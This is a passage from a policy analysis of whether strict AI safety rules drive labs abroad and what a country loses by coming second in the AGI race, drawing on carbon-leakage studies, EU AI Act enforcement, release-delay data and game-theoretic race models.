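A lab may not have to move everything to avoid strict rules. Lau and colleagues reported that Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a lab in a strict country could also train abroad while its researchers stay at home. A rule that covers only computers inside the country would not apply to that training. If the rule instead bound the company wherever it trains, much as the CLOUD Act binds companies wherever they store data, the lab would have to move its headquarters as well to escape it.

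### The older economics of mobile polluters

*Noncooperative Equilibria in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations are Endogenous* (Markusen, Morey and Olewiler, 1995) studies a similar problem with factories. It models two regions and one polluting firm, which can run a plant in each region, serve both from one plant or shut down. Concentrating production in one plant lowers its average cost, but running two avoids the cost of shipping goods between the regions. Each region sets the pollution tax or standard that suits it best, given the other region's choice.

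If the pollution does moderate harm, each region would lose by driving the firm out, so the two usually undercut each other's taxes. If it does severe harm, each region wants the firm to produce only in the other, and both keep raising their taxes until the firm leaves the market, a result called "Not in my backyard". Hoel (1997), in *Environmental Policy with Endogenous Plant Locations*, also finds that competition between governments can make environmental policy either laxer or stricter than cooperation would.

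With AGI, competition between governments is more likely to make rules too lax. Pushing a dirty factory across the border gives a country cleaner air, but pushing out an AI lab makes it no safer from a misaligned AGI, because the catastrophe would reach it anyway. Its government therefore has little reason to be stricter than its neighbours for its own protection, but still has a reason to undercut them because it wants the lab.

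*Environmental Policy When Market Structure and Plant Locations are Endogenous*, an earlier paper by the same economists, uses a model to show that exit can be sudden. At critical levels, a small change in policy makes a firm open, close or move a whole plant. There are only a few frontier labs, so q1 could fall just as abruptly. If moving would cost a lab 5, it stays when the rules on development cost it 4.9 and leaves when they cost it 5.1, so its behaviour under the milder rules doesn't show that it is close to leaving.

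Carbon emissions are a closer parallel than local pollution, because they do the same damage wherever they occur. Carbon leakage is the share of a country's emission cuts that reappears abroad, for instance because production moves. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 27 as a result, leakage is 27 per cent, and the world still emits 73 tonnes less.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, estimates of leakage ranged from −8.25 to 90 per cent, with a mean of about 27 per cent. Leakage is negative when emissions abroad fall too, for example because cleaner technology spreads. Estimated leakage was about 4.7 percentage points lower for each additional 10 per cent of global emissions a scheme covered. One study cited in the review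 estimates that leakage from lost competitiveness would fall from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the EU's efforts.

These figures are predictions. Studies of what happened afterwards found that some companies had shifted investment out of the EU's scheme and Chinese pilot schemes, but Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on trade in goods as mixed. The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* uses data on manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and puts the median leakage rate at about 3 per cent and the average at 14 per cent. The average is higher because leakage is high in a few cases, especially in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals.

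Opponents of strict AI rules in effect assume leakage of 100 per cent. They would be badly wrong if AI behaved like carbon. But carbon emissions add up, so each tonne a country cuts helps a little, whereas in a race foreign labs can replace a lab that drops out without expanding, just by carrying on. As in the general formulas, any chance of coming first that home labs lose then passes entirely to labs abroad. A partial cut would help mainly if the foreign labs needed longer to reach AGI than the home labs would have.

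Moving is also easier for an AI lab than for a steelmaker, which can't take its plant across a border. A lab can copy a finished model abroad very quickly, although its chips and researchers are harder to replace.

Some lessons from climate policy do carry over to AI. Companies have fewer places to move when more countries adopt the rules, and they gain less by moving when the rules apply to whatever is sold in a country, wherever it was made. Border carbon charges are the climate equivalent of such rules on sale, because they make importers pay for emissions from goods made abroad. The EU and Britain are introducing them for imports such as steel and cement, according to IISD's *The State of BCAs 2025*. Safety methods could also spread abroad as clean technology does, which would raise r1 and make leakage negative.

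### Threats to leave Europe

The best-known exit threat in AI came while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. On 24 May 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't comply. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, answered that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Two days after the warning, Altman said OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023).

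The threat wasn't very credible. The Decoder (2023) judged that OpenAI had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. Leaving would have made sense only if compliance cost more than the whole market was worth, including the advantage a rival would gain. Altman had also told Reuters he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back", which makes the warning look more like part of a negotiation than a plan. Even if OpenAI had stopped serving European customers, its research wouldn't have moved, because it develops its models mainly in the United States.

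Companies sometimes give up large markets. Lancieri and colleagues point out that Google and Meta left China because they would not accept some of its regulatory demands. But both kept developing their technology elsewhere.

The threat of exit can also weaken regulation even if no company leaves. Lancieri and colleagues report that European companies used the fear of falling behind in AI to obtain friendlier terms in the Act. In the numerical game, a government makes no rules if it expects evasion to succeed, and may make weaker ones if it expects only some evasion. Counting only the companies that leave would therefore understate how much exit influences regulation.

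### Late and missing products

Delayed products are much better documented than departures. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11 per cent were released later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7 per cent, according to Euronews (2026). Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases in the dataset.

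Meta delayed or withheld 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. Anthropic released the web app for its Claude 3 Opus model 71 days later in the EU than in the United States. The delay was a loss to European users, but Anthropic had already built the model.

Most of these delays had little to do with AI safety rules. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, attributes most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any during the period.

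Enforcement seems to matter as much as the text of the law. Britain has kept data protection rules similar to the EU's, yet fewer models arrived late there. According to *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, on the Croatian news site tportal, the researchers attribute this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to training and releasing models. A government may therefore be able to reduce delays by explaining its rules sooner, without weakening them.

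These findings call for some caution because GovAI inferred the most likely reason for each delay from public sources, and its report hasn't had formal peer review. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators when a product is late because it wasn't ready.

Companies can withdraw from only part of a market, as Apple did with its new digital assistant. Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage* reports that in June 2026 Apple said it couldn't launch Siri AI on iPhones or iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, saying regulators would require it to give rival assistants direct access to users' private data. Apple said they had rejected its proposals for a European version. It still planned to offer the assistant in the EU on Macs, watches and headsets, and hoped to bring it to phones eventually. Blaming the regulators publicly also put pressure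 on them to settle the dispute.

### The EU's new powers

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. For the most capable models, developers must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

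Moving abroad doesn't remove these duties, since they don't depend on where a lab trains its models. Keeping a model off the market may not remove them either. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release publicly. If so, the EU could regulate some of the internal use that rules on sale ordinarily miss, though enforcing this against a lab in California would be much harder than blocking its product from the EU market.

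The fines alone are unlikely to drive a large company out of the EU. If it earns a fifth of its turnover there, a fine of 3 per cent of global turnover equals 15 per cent of a year's European turnover. That is a large sum, but probably less than the market is worth over several years. The threat of exclusion gives a company even less reason to leave early, since it would lose the same customers by withdrawing. The cost of compliance is more likely to make it leave, especially if the Commission demands changes to the model.

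A company may also stay and break the rules. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators who tend to copy whichever of their peers are doing best. Developers gain by complying only if:

penalty × share of users who adopt AI × share of regulators who enforce > cost of compliance

If 80 per cent of users adopt AI and half of the regulators enforce the rules, the penalty must be more than 2.5 times the cost of compliance.

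In the basic version of the model, regulators always lose more by enforcing than they gain, so they stop, and even a severe penalty then fails to deter developers. Regulators can keep enforcing if governments reward them for catching offenders, or if users refuse to adopt AI when the regulator has a poor record. The basic model leaves out the Commission's political reasons for enforcing the Act. Still, companies will probably learn more from how the Commission treats the first serious offender than from the maximum fine.

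By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and GovAI's data end before it received them. It is too early to tell whether the Act will cause more delays or whether companies will treat it as an ordinary cost of selling in Europe.

### Has development moved?

None of these European cases involved a lab moving its development to escape safety rules. The EU is a weak test of whether labs would do so, because it has few frontier labs to lose. California has several, so its laws should be a better test.

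In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safeguards on the development of AI models. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies successfully pressed him to veto it by appealing to the innovation race. Because the bill never became law, no lab had to decide whether to leave. Other warnings about state laws, such as Schruers's about services leaving strict states, don't concern AI development.

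California did pass a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to publish their safety protocols. eTrade for all calls it the first enforceable American regime aimed at the most powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law.

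Legislators have mostly passed rules that cost labs little, so labs have had little reason to move. The fact that they stayed under California's SB 53 doesn't show that they would stay under a licensing requirement or a cap on training.

There is some evidence that laws influence where companies work. Google put its book scanning in the United States for legal reasons, and developers of AI models may have a similar incentive. The AI Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues therefore think that companies may want to keep training out of Europe, but they don't identify any lab that has moved its training for this reason.

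In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) rejects the idea that regulation drives AI companies away, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these generally had only small effects on competitiveness. That fits the low median in the OECD estimates, but investment shifted out of the EU's carbon scheme, which counts against any general claim that companies don't move. His argument is also about well-designed rules, and even a well-designed licence could delay a lab by months it doesn't think it can spare.

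Whether a lab moves also depends on where it could go. Lancieri and colleagues describe Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded some of Biden's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. A European lab facing strict rules would have an obvious destination. An American lab would have to find another country with laxer rules and enough chips, capital and researchers, and persuade the US government to let its technology leave. Strict US rules would therefore probably lower q1 more by slowing labs down than by driving them out.

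## If alignment succeeds: what a regulating country loses by coming second

If the first AGI is certain to be aligned, whoever builds it, strict rules affect only who wins. Their cost in the general payoff formula is then the fall in the chance of coming first, times the extra value of winning:

(q0 − q1)(A − B)

The country still gains overall if the net local benefit, h, is larger than this.

If A is 10 and B is 4, as before, a fall in the chance of coming first from 0.3 to 0.1 means an expected loss of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The loss is small if the rules barely slow the labs, even when coming first is worth a lot. It is also small if the country can live almost as well with somebody else's AGI.

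### How much the winner gets

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the prize as a market that two players share. If the AGI is aligned and worth V, the first to deploy it gets (1 − S)V and the second gets SV. Leaving aside what the players spend on the race, A − B is then (1 − 2S)V. Setting A to 10 and B to 4 gives a V of 14 and an S of about 0.29. If S were zero, the winner would get all 14, and if S were one half, neither player would gain by coming first. The paper treats the race as winner-takes-all, so it puts S near zero.

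B can fall below zero, unlike a market share. Many supporters of racing fear that a foreign winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning before criticising it. AGI would automate most or all labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up research and economic growth. The leader would then turn its economic and technological superiority into military superiority. If AI also speeds up AI research, each advance helps to produce the next, and a small lead could grow quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a point beyond which the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. If defeat by such a rival makes B −20, then A − B is 30, and the same fall in the chance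 of coming first means an expected loss of 6 instead of 1.2.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would have to do two things to give a country a decisive military advantage: produce an extremely rapid leap in military power, and stop a nuclear-armed rival from credibly threatening to retaliate. They focus on superintelligence because they think it gives the clearest case for such an advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report worries that it could remove the threat of retaliation by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

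Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that one more step in AI capability would be enough to give a country power over its rivals. An AI at level 30 might give its owner power over a country with an AI at level 15, but not over one with an AI at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been slow, so a country with a more capable AI may still have to wait for factories to produce them. A rival that expected to lose soon could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

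Even a country whose AI starts improving itself first could be overtaken. Suppose its AI starts 12 weeks before its rival's and doubles in ability every four weeks, while the rival's doubles every three. The leader's AI is eight times as capable when the rival's starts, but the rival's catches up 36 weeks later and then pulls ahead. A commenter on *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, by the blogger Rohit Krishnan, makes this argument and says the main uncertainty is whether the leader could use its temporary lead to stop others from following, for instance by buying up all the chips.

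Coming second looks much less serious if the winner doesn't dominate other countries. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that "winning" the race for electricity didn't change the balance of power, and all developed countries have electricity today. Krishnan similarly writes that if AI turns out to be very useful but ordinary, losing means ending up like Europe, which is "not that bad", whereas the loss would be permanent if AI becomes something like a god.

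The profits may also go to people other than the builders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that competition will push down the price of measurable work that AI can do, towards the cost of the computing power. People would then earn more by checking AI's work, proving where data came from and insuring against mistakes. A country could do all of that with a foreign AGI. However, this prediction comes from an economic model and depends on access to AI staying cheap.

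Even if foreign domination is unlikely, avoiding it can account for most of the prize. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign winner dominates everyone, in which case B is −20, and a 90 per cent chance that its AGI spreads much as electricity did, in which case B is 9. The average value of B is then 6.1 and A − B is 3.9, compared with 1 if domination were impossible. So someone who thinks domination is unlikely still has a reason to care who wins.

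A regulating country may also lose less by coming second than the race's supporters assume. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States, and that a country about to win might provoke a preventive war. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over its AI programme, but think it more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. A government should subtract these risks from the benefits of winning.

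### How far behind the followers are

A follower can avoid much of the leader's work. It can use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one, and it can often get those answers through ordinary paid access. It can also steal the model. On a scale of five security levels, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at two or three, while only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They add that the gap might still widen, because a leader's AI could discover much more efficient ways of training its successors.

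The best measurements are of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these models are Chinese. Most figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which compares open-weight models with the leading closed ones. Inc. Russia reports on a test of one Chinese model by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives a later estimate for Chinese models in general.

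| What the comparison covers | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|
| Open models overall, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 3 months |
| Open models overall, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested by NIST in April 2026 (Inc. Russia) | about 8 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
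| Chinese models, late 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | up to 9 months |

The rows measure different things, so they don't prove that the gap is growing. The four-month lag equals 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

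Bloomberg Intelligence gives a very different impression. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), it found in October that the best Chinese model scored only 3 per cent below the best American one on the LiveBench test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But a 3 per cent difference in score can be consistent with a lead of several months, because a test may have little room left to tell the leading models apart when they all score above 80 out of 100. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

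Tom's Hardware attributes the possible widening to the US government making it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and to American labs strengthening their defences against distillation. The leading Chinese labs have denied that distillation explains their progress.

A lag of four to nine months is too short to give anyone a lasting monopoly over an ordinary technology. Abiri makes a similar point when he calls it irrational to give up permanent safety for a lead that vanishes within months. This argument is less persuasive to people who expect self-improving AI, since they think a few months at the right time could be decisive. Today's followers also learn largely from models the leaders have released, so a lab that kept its AGI for internal use would give them much less to copy.

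### What safety duties cost a lab

The other factor is how much strict rules reduce the chance of coming first. In late 2025 Alexander gave a rough estimate in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at the main duties of the biggest labs under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill: publishing their safety policies, protecting whistleblowers, testing for abilities that could cause mass casualties and reporting the results.

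He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, had yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that a large lab would need $25 million. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth to that cost. People who worked at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent instead. He allowed another 1 per cent for the next two demands: outside audits and chips that report their location.

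Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. If training costs 2 per cent more in the United States, the largest model it can afford is about 9.8 times the size of China's best. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, that 2 per cent shortens the lead by only three to six days. Even rules that doubled the cost of training would shorten it by about four to seven months.

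Chip policy could matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and 10 times as much with it. If Washington also allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio could fall to about 2. By the same conversion, a lasting fall from 10 to 2 would set the United States back roughly eight to seventeen months. Alexander says some opponents of safety rules are inconsistent because they worry about a 1 per cent cost but support selling the chips.

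Others doubt that chip controls secure a lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, observe that the gap narrowed during three years of restrictions, and think the restrictions may have pushed China to build a cheaper AI industry of its own. But that doesn't show what would have happened without the controls, and the recent trouble over rented chips suggests that Chinese labs still need those chips. The safety duties are no more expensive whether or not the controls secure a lead.

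Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with the conclusion. He thinks a company can't separate compliance from the rest of its work, because each additional approval slows everybody down. At Facebook, for example, about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5 per cent) work in the legal department, but he believes they slow the business by much more than 2.5 per cent. He also worries that talented young engineers will avoid labs with a lot of compliance work. A commenter who knows many AI researchers doubts this, since most of them want to build AGI with some care and many have moved to Anthropic.

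Alexander's 1 per cent estimate already includes a tenfold allowance for complexity, staff and delay, so Krishnan's objection partly double-counts them. But Alexander based that allowance on what a few unnamed people at labs said, and Krishnan has no measurement of his own. The estimate is useful for disclosure and testing duties, but it doesn't cover a licence that delays training by six months or a cap that forbids a large model.

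Some rules may help a lab stay ahead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Alexander thinks this kind of requirement could keep American secrets from China. Krishnan replies that labs already protect models worth billions, and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them. If he is right, the rules add little security, but they also put little burden on labs that already comply.

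Whether a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Dario Amodei has written that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian suspects that anxiety about China will always keep the required lead slightly larger than the actual one. Amodei's rule at least allows a delay to be compared with the current lead. On current figures, a delay of days uses up very little of that lead, while a delay of six months might use up all of it.

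### The rules that China already has

A country that regulates its AI labs loses less ground if foreign labs face rules too. China has regulated AI for years, though American opponents of regulation often assume that Chinese labs face no rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, on synthetic media from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of 2025, more than 700 large models had completed this filing.

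This is good evidence that a government can review models before release without stopping its industry from following the leaders quickly. It is weaker evidence that China restrains the race to AGI, because the duty, like other rules on sale, leaves out models that a lab uses only internally. China also uses it to control content, and passing a check on content doesn't make a model aligned. No country has tested whether its industry could follow as quickly under strict limits on training.

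China's chip policy suggests that it isn't racing as fast as it can. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country that put the race above everything else wouldn't refuse the better chip. Rendall and colleagues also see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Krishnan is less sure, because Liang Wenfeng, who heads DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity. An American regulator therefore has some leeway now but can't assume that it will last.

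### Local gains and costs

The remaining term, h, may include a local gain from protection against smaller accidents and the panic after them. Alexander imagines a faulty AI that brings down a few websites, or terrorists who use AI to make a handful of people ill. A frightened government might then clamp down on the AI industry as governments did on aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Suppose the country would lose 5 from such an overreaction, and modest rules halve the probability of one from 20 to 10 per cent. The rules would then add 0.5 to h.

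Krishnan uses the same aviation example to argue the opposite. He fears that sensible first rules create a regulatory apparatus that keeps growing, as he says happened in aviation and in finance after 2008. But in both cases the heavy rules followed a disaster, which fits Alexander's argument better.

Rules may also make people more willing to use AI. Abiri says that companies report faster development under well-designed rules. He also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD, which seems to overstate the role of one cause among many. Catalini and colleagues offer a better reason to expect a gain. If checking AI's work becomes scarcer than the work itself, a country that trains inspectors and builds good tests early will have skills to sell. Strict rules would help only if they required effective checks, because people don't learn to find dangerous models by filling in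 forms.

The losses from regulation depend heavily on whom the rules cover. A safety test for a few frontier labs places no duties on schools or hospitals. According to Alexander, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires any institution that uses AI to make decisions to assess the AI for discrimination every year. He thinks such laws could help China more than safety duties on labs would, because China hopes to win by using AI in factories and drones. A rule that slows the use of AI reduces what the country gains from an AGI no matter who builds it, so it lowers both A and B and may not change the gap between them.

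People who warn against overregulation usually point to Europe. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour regulation, say that Europe's near lack of frontier AI companies shows the danger of too much of it, but they also mention its shortage of venture capital. We can't tell from Europe's example how much each contributed. Krishnan fears that safety rules might turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI", though he doesn't think most current proposals would.

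### A country with leading labs

In this example, the host country's labs are equally likely to finish anywhere between ten months ahead of the foreign labs and two months behind. On average they finish four months ahead, which matches Epoch AI's overall figure for open models. Their probability of finishing first is 10/12, or 0.83, and each month of delay lowers it by 1/12. The table shows how large h must be to make up for a delay when A is 10. All the numbers are illustrative.

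| | Gains spread widely (B = 9) | Winner gets more (B = 4) | Winner dominates (B = −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week's delay | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Six months' delay | 0.5 | 3 | 15 |

A gain of 0.5 from avoiding an overreaction would offset the loss from a week's delay in the first two columns and nearly offset it in the third. It would offset the loss from a six-month delay only if the gains from AGI spread widely, and then only just. So a host can justify duties like Alexander's on almost any view of what coming first is worth. It can justify a long delay in the aligned column only if it thinks coming second is nearly harmless or the local benefits are very large.

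The table assumes that foreign labs keep their pace. If their own government slowed them by three months, a six-month delay at home would reduce the lead by only three months, and the required h would halve.

### A market with almost no labs

A jurisdiction like the EU is unlikely to win the race, so strict rules can't reduce its chances much. If its chance of hosting the first AGI is 1 per cent, it loses at most 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, even if the rules drive out every lab. The loss rises only to 0.30 if a foreign winner would dominate everyone. Its rules also have little effect on which foreign country wins, so fear of a Chinese victory is a weak reason for Europe to deregulate its few labs.

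A market has more to lose through B. A foreign AGI is worth less to a country whose people get it late, and European users already wait longer for some models. If strict rules reduce the country's B by a tenth, it loses 0.4, more than six times what it could lose in the race. Lost investment would also count against h. A market should therefore worry more about whether foreign labs will keep serving it than about its place in the race.

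A country can lose access to the leading models even if its own rules are lax. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible flaw in their safeguards against cyberattacks. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The department later reversed its ban on Fable 5, but Graylin and Rosenwasser report that by 1 July the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

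A country that loses access in this way can turn to open models. The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run. Singapore has built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen. A country that relies on open models may be several months behind, but no foreign government can switch off a model that the country runs on its own computers. The country may not be able to get an AGI this way, because the lab that builds one may not release it.

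## If alignment fails: does one country's restraint change the risk?

A misaligned AGI would harm every country alike, so strict rules can help only by making one less likely. Opponents usually assume the rules can't do that while rivals keep racing.

Published models of the race disagree about whether one country's restraint changes the risk. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, and in the finance scholar David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a country that holds back alone does not change the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), a clear leader can cut the risk by two-thirds by holding back alone. All three models have two players, a prize for coming first and a catastrophe that hits both. They disagree because of a few assumptions about who wins and whose caution affects the risk.

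### A cost that either country can trigger

Abraham and colleagues describe a game in which two countries choose at the same time between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The one that builds AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one holds back, its chance falls to x, which is below one half. For a country whose rival accelerates, q0 is therefore 0.5 and q1 is x.

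If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, k, separate from any prize they win. Abraham and colleagues call this loss c and apply it with certainty whenever either country accelerates, so it is an average over good and bad outcomes, not the loss from a catastrophe itself. For example, if acceleration adds three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 40, k is 0.03 × 40 = 1.2.

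The table gives the first country's expected payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − k |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − k | 0.5A + 0.5B − k |

With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, these become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 7 | 5.8 − k |
| Country accelerates | 8.2 − k | 7 − k |

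If the rival accelerates, the country suffers the loss k whether or not it holds back, so k doesn't affect the comparison. Holding back leaves the country worse off by (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, whether k is 1 or 1,000.

If the rival holds back, the country pays k only if it accelerates. It then does better to accelerate if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > k

The dividing value is again 1.2. Below it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which accelerating is the dominant strategy, and above it the game becomes a coordination game. But however great the danger, neither country has a reason to slow down if the other doesn't.

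That result follows from two assumptions about k. The countries bear k in full even if the careful one wins with an AGI it built at the baseline pace. They also bear no more when both accelerate than when only one does. So in this model, one country's restraint can't lower the risk from a rival that accelerates.

The first assumption makes sense for some of the dangers that Abraham and colleagues include in the cost, such as a great-power war that the race could provoke. It makes less sense for misalignment, where the danger comes from the system that wins the race.

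Suppose instead that both countries lose k only if an accelerating country wins. (This variation isn't in the RAND report.) Against a rival that accelerates, holding back gives 5.8 − 0.7k, because the careful country wins 30 per cent of the time and neither country then loses k. Accelerating gives 7 − k, so holding back is better if k is above 4. A k of 4 would mean that haste adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 40. Against a rival that holds back, holding back is better if k is above about 1.7. So both countries race if k is below about 1.7, and they are in a coordination game if it is between about 1.7 and 4. Above 4, each does better by holding back whatever the other does.

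The result depends heavily on x, the careful country's chance of winning. If x were 0.1 instead of 0.3, k would have to exceed 24 for holding back alone to be worthwhile.

Relaxing the second assumption has a similar effect, and Abraham and colleagues suggest it as an extension. If a second racing country adds its own danger, a country that holds back avoids that added harm even if its rival races. It should then hold back if the harm avoided is greater than 1.2.

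AGI takes years to develop, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until it arrives, earning returns on ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, nine rounds of these returns come first on average. A country that always holds back against a rival that always accelerates still can't avoid k. But it can make up the loss of 1.2 if holding back earns it at least 0.13 more per round than racing would, perhaps because customers trust its products. These extra returns play the same role as h.

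Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. If k is 0.2, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. A country earns 1 per round if both hold back, 0.8 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. Over repeated rounds, holding back together is worth 16 to each country, while breaking the arrangement is worth only 14.75. The threat requires each country to make its restraint conditional on the other's, which an ordinary domestic law doesn't do.

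### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan's model starts later in the race, when both countries could deploy an AGI and each must decide whether to deploy first. Deploying costs I. The AGI is aligned with probability π, whichever country deploys it. As before, V is the value of an aligned AGI and S is the second country's share of it, so A is (1 − S)V. Tan's D, the loss from ruin, is the same as c in the general formulas.

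The country that deploys first expects:

πA − (1 − π)c − I

The country that waits expects:

πB − (1 − π)c

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)c, appears in both lines. When the country compares them, this loss drops out and leaves π(A − B) − I. Going first is better if that difference is positive. Since A − B equals (1 − 2S)V, this gives the deployment threshold:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A country might also ask whether deploying is better than a world without AGI, which is worth zero. For that, the first payoff has to be positive, which gives the break-even threshold:

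V > (I + (1 − π)c) / ((1 − S)π)

The size of the catastrophe affects only the break-even threshold. The table shows both thresholds when A = 10 and B = 4 (so V = 14 and S = 2/7), the chance of alignment is 0.8, and deployment costs 2.

| | c = 40 | c = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment threshold | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Break-even threshold | 17.5 | 31.5 |
| Payoff from deploying first | −2 | −10 |
| Payoff from waiting | −4.8 | −12.8 |

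In both columns V lies between the two thresholds. The country deploys although it expects to lose by it, because it expects to lose 2.8 more by waiting. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe widens it. The region exists if c is larger than IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), which is about 6.7 here. (The condition in the paper's proof is different and doesn't follow from its two thresholds.)

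Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarms governments, would not slow the race by itself. Governments might raise their estimate of c, but c does not affect the decision to deploy.

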